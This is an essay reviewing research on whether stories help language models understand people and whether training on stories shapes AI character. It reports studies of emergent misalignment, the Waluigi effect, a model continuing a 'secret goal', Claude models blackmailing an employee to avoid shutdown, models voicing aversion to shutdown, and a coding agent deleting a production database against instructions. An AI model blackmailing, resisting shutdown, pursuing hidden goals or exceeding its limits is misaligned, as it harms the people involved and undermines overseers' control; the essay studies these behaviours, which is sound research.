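*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a correct explanation is evidence of understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, the fake settlements that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

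Their argument starts with why exams work for people. Let an interpretation $f$ of a concept be a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct rule. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if every interpretation a human might hold satisfies

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Anyone who gets these few questions right will get the others right too, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, it can pass the same exam without understanding what a haiku is.

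Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they had correctly defined. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't.

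All seven models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. People also fail to apply concepts they can define. Many people who can explain the sunk cost fallacy have sat through a bad film because they had paid for the ticket. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with selected examples.

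The argument about exams is more likely to hold up over time than the numbers. A person who can explain why Cinderella's stepmother resents her can probably recognise resentment in an office. A developer can't assume the same of a model, and has to test it on office situations too.

*The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yi and colleagues had models play characters from four moral levels. The models played kind and helpful characters well but got steadily worse as the characters became less virtuous, and they tended to replace subtle malice with plain aggression. Yi and colleagues mainly blame safety training. If they are right, the models may understand scheming characters well and only be bad at playing them. The difference matters because most users have mixed motives, and an assistant that failed to understand those motives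 would have trouble dealing with them.

### One plot for 236 countries

A model can contain many kinds of story and still produce mostly one kind. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, changing only the nationality in a one-line prompt. In most of the stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town, discovers that it is losing touch with its traditions, and revives it by organising a festival or something similar.

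The local details vary. Nearly half of the American stories have titles beginning "The Last Train", and Palestinian stories almost always include an olive tree. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman often meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village is out of balance with nature. Twenty of the Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, the Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family, beats his opponents with cheerful tricks, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going home. GPT-4o-mini's training data very probably included these tales, but this kind of plot hardly affected the stories it generated for Norway.

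The experiment covered one small model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers read closely only the stories from four countries and sampled the rest. They point out that writers get much better stories by working with a model over several exchanges, so the result shows only what this model did by default. The default still matters because people who ask for advice rarely tell a model which plot to avoid. If advice followed the same pattern, the model might tell the eldest son that his future lay in saving the farm.

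### Predicting what individuals will answer

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict real people's answers. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later.

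The researchers gave a model different information about each person and had it predict that person's answers. They removed survey questions that closely matched something in the interview. The table shows the results from their 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
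| The person's short description of themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

A model that has read a great many stories and knows someone's demographic facts is much like an assistant that has a story library and knows its user's country. The model did far better than chance, so its general knowledge helped a lot, but it did only about one point better than giving everybody the same answer. Adding the interview improved its result by nine points.

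When the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The transcripts directly contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work.

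Interviews did not help the model predict what people did with money. The participants also played five games for real stakes, in which they could share money, trust a stranger or keep everything. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake.

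Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with "digital twins", models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, whose subjects ranged from hiring algorithms to misinformation. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers came to the person's, was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and 0.734 for one given no personal information.

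The personal data did help the twins rank people, raising the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.15 for the demographic version to 0.20. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the demographic version predicts 3 for both people and the twins predict 3 and 5, both methods are one point off for each person, but only the twins correctly identify who feels less in control.

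Park's participants had already discussed many of the subjects that the survey later covered, while Peng's studies deliberately covered new ones. This may explain much of the difference. A person's own account seems to help most with questions close to what they have already talked about.

### Predicting difficult decisions

Knowing someone's survey opinions still falls short of knowing what they want when values conflict. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each and then gave them 25 dilemmas with no right answer. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0 per cent of their answers when given the full interviews and 39.2 per cent when given no information about them. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7 per cent of the time.

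Su and colleagues had a second model examine the errors, and in 85 per cent of them it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms that were relevant to the dilemmas but did not settle them. For example, knowing that a woman sincerely values both honesty and kindness is not enough to predict what she will tell her dying father.

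Follow-up questions in the interviews helped GPT-5 guess participants' personality types, but the interviews were poor evidence about their decisions. The second model judged the transcripts without seeing the participants' choices and found relevant evidence in about half the cases. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35 per cent of the time, while the majority's answer matched it 48 per cent of the time.

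The sample was small, but the results make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. The results may also partly reflect people's inconsistency rather than the method. If someone would answer a dilemma differently next week, no interview could reliably predict their answer.

### What a person's own account adds

These experiments support Russell's suggestion that a machine start with general knowledge and then learn from the individual. Cultural knowledge gets the model to the majority's answer, and the person's own words sometimes move it further. *LifeSentence* (2026) also found that when models predicted the course of someone's life, pretraining made up for having data on fewer people.

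Stories are still relevant when a model can interview people, because it needs general knowledge to interpret what someone tells it. To infer that a student has no supervisor, for example, it needs background knowledge of students' lives. But current models already have most of this knowledge, so another thousand folktales would probably add less than the user's answers to a few questions.

A person's own stories may be better evidence about them than labels applied to them. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a concrete memory from an interview predicted people's other answers slightly better than a description of their traits did, though a model did the scoring. The result is still consistent with the complaint that motive labels leave out the circumstances that made the motive matter.

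People who differ from the majority remain the hardest to predict. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that six recent models, predicting the life satisfaction of 93,901 survey respondents, largely preserved the differences between social groups but made individuals much too alike. In the dilemma experiment, the interviews less often contained relevant evidence when the participant disagreed with the majority, which is when the model most needed it.

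Su and colleagues also found 31 cases in which GPT-5 cited the right passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had compromised or walked away. These cases are too few to establish much, but we would expect this kind of mistake from a reader who took the morals of stories as descriptions of people.

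Park's results are more encouraging. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched that person's 61 per cent of the time and those of a model with no personal information 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the model with no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Models can therefore move away from the general pattern if they have enough information on the right subject.

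### Prediction as understanding

A defender of story libraries can reply that understanding people is simply predicting them well in new cases. You can't look inside a friend's head, but you say she understands you if she reliably foresees what will hurt or please you, even in situations new to you both. You don't ask how her words got their meaning. If a machine predicted people as well as she does, it would be right to say that it understands them too.

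This reply is largely right, and the argument about Potemkin understanding does not refute it. Mancoridis and colleagues define the correct interpretation of a concept as the one that gets every case right. They deny only that a few good answers from a model guarantee that its other answers will be good, and the defender can accept that.

But the reply sets a demanding standard, because people often do what they would rather not do. The new cases therefore have to include some in which people's circumstances change. Suppose the eldest son has stayed on the farm and his sister offers to take it over. A model that predicted his relief would understand something about him that it could have missed even while correctly predicting every day of his work.

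A high average score is not enough to show understanding either, since a model can get one by always choosing the majority's answer. On the evidence so far, current models can come fairly close to understanding an American's survey opinions after a long interview, but they do not yet understand people's difficult decisions.

### A test with and without the library

The swapped-library experiment would show whether a society's stories contain information about its members. Another experiment could show whether that information helps a model understand someone who has already stated his own views.

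Researchers would interview people and then ask what they would choose in situations the interview had not covered, including some where an obstacle disappears, as when the sister offers to take the farm. A model would predict each person's answers from either basic facts about them or their interview, in each case with and without the library. Nobody can easily remove folktales from a model that has already trained on them, so the experiment would measure what the sorted and labelled collection adds. When the model doesn't get the library, it would get the same amount of ordinary text about the person's society, in case extra text of any kind improves its predictions.

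Participants would answer again two weeks later, because a model can hardly be expected to predict people better than they agree with themselves. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without the library, $a_L$ the accuracy with it and $a_R$ the participants' agreement with their own earlier answers, the share of the possible improvement that the library achieves is

$$\frac{a_L-a_0}{a_R-a_0}$$

For comparison, replacing demographic facts with an interview in Park's experiment closed $(69.4-60.4)/(79.5-60.4)$, or 47 per cent, of the gap. Su and colleagues' dilemma study had 46 participants and could estimate differences to within about three percentage points. The new experiment would need roughly 500 people answering the same number of questions to get within one point.

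Supporters of the library need to show that it helps even when the model has an interview with the person, because it would then be improving the model's interpretation of what people say. If it helped only when there was no interview, it would be a substitute for asking people what they want.

The researchers should report separate scores for people who depart from the pattern, because the overall score can rise while predictions about those people get worse. For example, if 80 of 100 eldest sons want to stay on the farm and 20 want to leave, a model without the library might correctly predict 60 of those who want to stay and 10 of those who want to leave. With the library, it might correctly predict 76 of those who want to stay but only 4 of those who want to leave. Its accuracy would rise from 70 to 80 per cent, but it would be wrong about 16 of the 20 sons who want to leave, up from 10.

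## Whether training on stories changes what an AI does

A model's understanding of people does not determine how it treats them. It could correctly predict that an eldest son wants to leave the farm, but still write a letter promising to stay when he asks for help writing to his father. Pretraining teaches a model to predict villains as well as heroes, so how it treats a user depends on which character it plays.

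Stories might influence which character an AI plays, apart from what they teach it about people. Several research groups have tested this by training language models on stories and articles, though nearly all of these were new texts about AIs, not folktales.

### One character out of many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this influence could work. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, from real people to film robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. The three authors work at Anthropic and don't claim that this account is original, but they have gathered the evidence for it.

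Some of the evidence comes from a side effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained to write computer code with security holes also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the code had nothing to do with either. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because a malicious character might write such code, so training on it makes the model more likely to be malicious in other situations too. The side effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because a helpful person would also write it on request.

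Some of the characters an AI plays seem to come from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Developers don't train chatbots to make paperclips, but an AI that tries to fill the world with them is a stock example in writing about AI risk.

The account may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play any particular character and keep it distinct from others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that training a model to play a character produced a fluent performance but hardly changed what the model internally treated as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed this broadly. Two models could therefore sound equally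 villainous even if training had broadly changed what only one of them treated as true.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the model would be an actor with alien aims of its own, and better stories would improve how it plays its character without changing those aims. At the other, the model would be a neutral simulator, and all the aims would belong to the character.

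### The villain who comes with the hero

In 2023 the LessWrong writer Cleo Nardo argued that teaching a model a good character also teaches it the opposite one. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after the malicious counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Once a hero has been described in detail, a few more words can turn him into a villain. Stories also tend to mention a rule because someone is going to break it. And villains often pretend to be good, while the reverse is rare. A model that predicts stories might therefore predict that a perfectly polite assistant will sooner or later turn out to be a villain, and then remain one.

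Marks and colleagues similarly worry that a model may simulate a whole plot as well as a character. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a man who means well at first becomes corrupt. If a model were continuing such a story, the assistant could be sincerely helpful today and still behave badly later, without having planned to.

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives this worry some support. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations in which the user became insulting, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations. In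 one example, the assistant first gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then told the user to bypass it after the user became rude.

So a model can keep its pleasant manner and still have learned to respond like a villain. But the researchers had written the villain into the stories. There is much weaker evidence for Nardo's claim that the hero alone would be enough to produce this effect.

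### Documents about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs that behaved badly, for one model, or well, for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and plot summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

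The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written thousands of matching documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook chapters on AI safety. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

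| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm. The rise also did not appear on the questions without matching documents. The fall to 9 per cent is too large to dismiss in the same way. That fall is less surprising because the model was trained on thousands of documents about each dilemma, but the fall to 6 per cent on the other questions shows that it had learned more than a set of answers. Those questions still resembled the rest in form and subject.

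All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about bad AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned a clear concept of it.

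This counts against the Waluigi argument, which holds that teaching a model a good character also teaches it the bad opposite. Many of the documents about good AIs describe an AI that considers misbehaving and decides against it, so by that argument they should have been risky to train on. Training on them worked much better than removing the subject altogether. But the test used only single questions, so it could not detect an assistant that behaves well for an hour and then changes.

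Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The loss in general ability was fairly small, with models trained on documents about good AIs scoring 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests.

Tice and colleagues also tried fiction. They had public-domain stories rewritten to include admirable AIs, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, gets a happy and steadfast AI companion. A second collection had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents about dilemmas. Most of the words in a novel describe plot, scenery and other characters, and a small model may be unable to apply a story's lesson to the situations an AI faces. The documents about dilemmas also had the advantage of resembling the test. The rewritten novels were among the least successful materials in these experiments, although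 they were the closest to inherited literature.

### Stories with an inner life

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In a test Anthropic had published the year before, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Older Claude models often threatened to expose the affair.

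Kutasov and colleagues think the model misbehaved because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so acting as an agent that could use email and faced an adversary was new to it. They suggest that it read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the name moved it further from the character it had learned in post-training.

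To change the model's predictions of how AIs behave, the researchers used synthetic document training, further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining text. The texts were about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on stories in which AIs behave well. After this and some ordinary chat training, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

The researchers compared training on the documents alone with training on the documents plus about 12,000 stories. Adding the stories cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary awkward conversations with users. The narrator reports what the AI is thinking and feeling as it sets a boundary, copes with its own mistakes or stays calm with someone difficult. Kutasov and colleagues hoped the stories would give the model something like a healthy human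 psychology, but they admit that stories about any kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

The improvement lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the rate was still 19 per cent, and getting Claude Opus 4.5 down to zero on these tests took several methods besides stories.

The models also answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained when the researchers added high-quality examples of the assistant's answers, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may have learned Claude's values partly as facts about somebody else, as a reader learns Hamlet's.

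### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, reports an attempt in March 2026 to repeat Tice's result under more realistic conditions. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

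On Tice's own questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In chat, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two tests. The first did better on the blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

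On blackmail and human well-being, models trained on either kind of document did better than models trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suspect that training on documents about misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent in a model, whatever the AI in the document does. If so, part of the benefit in other experiments may come from the topic rather than the good example.

### Why the results differ

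The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Small models trained from scratch | Claude models | Model the size of o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | Documents about AIs in the dilemmas on the test | Documents about Claude's constitution and stories that narrate an AI's thoughts | A sample of the documents about dilemmas |
| Later training | General, with some safety examples | Ordinary chat, then in some runs rewards for harmlessness | Reasoning, with no safety training |
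| Main result | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Effect on similar questions, none that was consistent on chat and agent tests |

The effect of training on stories probably depends most on how closely the test resembles the training text. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect was clear on questions that matched the documents, smaller on the textbook questions and absent in agents. Kutasov's stories don't seem to fit this pattern, because they helped on a blackmail test without mentioning blackmail. Blackmail is also one of the few realistic tests on which OpenAI's good documents helped, so the two experiments agree where they overlap. Unlike a coding task with an impossible time limit, the blackmail test reads like a thriller, which may make an AI's behavior on it unusually easy to influence with stories.

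Later training may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues followed the stories with training that rewarded good behaviour, and the benefits of the two added up. Stories might give a model a character that safety training can then strengthen. If so, OpenAI's researchers removed the step that would have made the documents useful. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with safety training included would test this.

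Kutasov and colleagues place more emphasis on the reasons for good behaviour. In another experiment, they trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set of direct examples 28 times as large. The better answers may have differed in other ways, but the results are hard to explain if only the AI's actions in the examples matter.

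Reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because the documents OpenAI used also included them. Those documents presented the reasons as a news report would, while Anthropic's stories narrated them through the character's thoughts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* suggests that this difference could matter.

 

In that 2026 paper, researchers told models that they were ordinary people talking with a counsellor and trained them on first-person reactions that implied a belief, such as that they were worthless. The belief carried over to other roles. In most comparisons, models trained to believe they were worthless were more than 12 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to believe they were worthy. But they were no more willing to help with harmful requests, so changing how a character feels about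 itself does not necessarily change how safely it behaves.

### Doubts about pretraining

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant it was trained to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude also seemed to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet don't share. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, training on documents that described Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more as companies devote more of their computing power to it.

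If this is right, a story library would have little lasting effect either, since training that removes the influence of stories like The Terminator would presumably also remove the influence of stories like Cinderella. Tice's results count against the strong version of the argument, because the effect of the good documents persisted after post-training. OpenAI's results fit it better, because further training on reasoning improved the model's behaviour more than the documents did on most of their tests.

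A reader of the AI Futures Project's article replied that a model may fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail the same way. If they are right, stories would matter most in unfamiliar situations, which are also the hardest to test in advance.

The effects of post-training also do not always carry over to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on situations much like the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

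### What models say about their own characters

A developer might hope to check the effect of stories by asking a model what kind of character it is. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel. They compared the answers with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Most of the models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic described themselves as heroic and angelic. GPT-5.0's ratings were close to those of Data, the conscientious android in *Star Trek*, while those of Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, resembled Macbeth's. Other open models gave contradictory ratings, such as Llama 4, which rated itself kind, respectful and traitorous.

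Prama and colleagues compare these flattering self-descriptions with reported failures. Lawyers have submitted court papers citing cases that chatbots invented. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless asked.

The study collected the failures from news reports and other research and did not measure how the 22 models behave, so it cannot show whether a model that resembles Macbeth does more damage than one that resembles Data. But it gives a good reason not to treat a model's description of itself as evidence of how it behaves, since the training that rewards a model for seeming kind also shapes its descriptions of its own kindness.

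### Stories about people

Anthropic's stories began with a specification. For the early experiments, researchers gave a model the constitution and asked for a story about an AI that embodied it, so the developers had already decided what good conduct was. Riedl had the more ambitious hope that a machine could use stories to discover values nobody had managed to write down. The success of Anthropic's stories shows that fiction can be used to teach a model values its developers have already chosen, but not that a model can discover values in fiction.

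Some researchers think inherited stories would be the wrong material. The Alignment Forum's *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a page created by Roger Dearnaley, calls for a collection of new or existing fiction about exemplary AIs. It argues that human conduct is not a good enough model because a well-behaved AI has to be far more selfless than real people are. Marks and colleagues add that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. That is certainly true of folktale heroes such as Brer Rabbit, whose great talent is staying alive.

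There is some evidence that a model can pick up an aversion to being shut down from text about people. *Story Imprinting* cites earlier research that identified the pretraining documents that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

The new experiments in *Story Imprinting* are more encouraging for Riedl, because all the characters are human and some of their attitudes are tacit. In one set of 4,000 stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but small details of body language, such as fingers pausing over the keys, suggest a dislike of the work. In another set, the helper seems to enjoy it. The researchers then asked the trained models to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. Models chose the spreadsheet 16 per cent of the time after the stories of dislike, 43 per cent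 after neutral stories and 66 per cent after the stories of enjoyment. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the models much more than stories about people.

The models copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the models picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. They also copied characters with mugs and sweatshirts from famous universities more than twice as often as otherwise identical characters with items from less famous ones, although nobody had intended to teach them this.

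This matters for folktales because an AI assistant has little in common with most of their heroes. It most resembles the helper among Propp's roles, and magical helpers are not always good examples. The genie in "Aladdin" obeys whoever has the lamp, including the magician who steals it. A model trained on the tale for what it shows about Aladdin's wishes might learn more from the genie.

These stories are still very different from folklore. A language model wrote them, they have hardly any plot, and thousands of them repeat the same planted trait. In some experiments, the effect became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary text. A folktale collection contains thousands of characters who want different things, and it would make up a tiny part of a model's training data.

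### An experiment with folktales

To test the original proposal, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model equal amounts of different extra text.

| Extra text | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|
| Folktales as collectors recorded them | To test the stories alone |
| The same tales with comments on what the characters want and why | To test what the labels add |
| The same tales with the comments swapped at random | To check that the content of the comments matters |
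| Non-fiction of similar age and style | To check that the effect comes from stories |
| New stories about well-behaved AIs | To compare folktales with a method that has had some success |

The experiment includes non-fiction because further training of almost any kind can change a model's behaviour. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less well aligned after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that the same amount of text from Reddit had a similar effect. Without the Reddit comparison, the result would have looked like proof that posts by AI agents are harmful. The swapped comments are needed because OpenAI's researchers found that documents about bad conduct sometimes helped as much as documents about good conduct. *MORABLES* (2025), a collection of fables paired with their morals, could supply some of the material, but the experiment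 would need tales from many more cultures.

This design measures only the effect of emphasising and explaining tales to a model, most of which were already in its training data. To measure the effect of the tales themselves, researchers could train small models from scratch with and without folklore, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. They could not remove all the folklore, because Cinderella also appears in films, advertisements and sports reports. Small models also cannot do realistic tasks, so researchers would need both versions of the experiment.

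All the copies would then go through the same post-training, including safety training. The researchers should test them on blackmail scenarios and on dull office work, in case stories help only in situations that resemble a story. They should repeat each training run several times, since two runs on the same text can differ by chance. They should also state in advance which result they expect.

None of those tests would show whether the model serves its users. To test that, the researchers would need volunteers with real tasks, including many whose wishes go against the usual story, such as sons who want to leave the farm and widows who do not want to move on. Each volunteer would work with one of the copies without knowing which, and some months later say whether it had done what they wanted. A model trained on folktales might refuse every opportunity for blackmail but still add a line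 to the eldest son's letter to his father, without the son asking, about coming home in time for the harvest.
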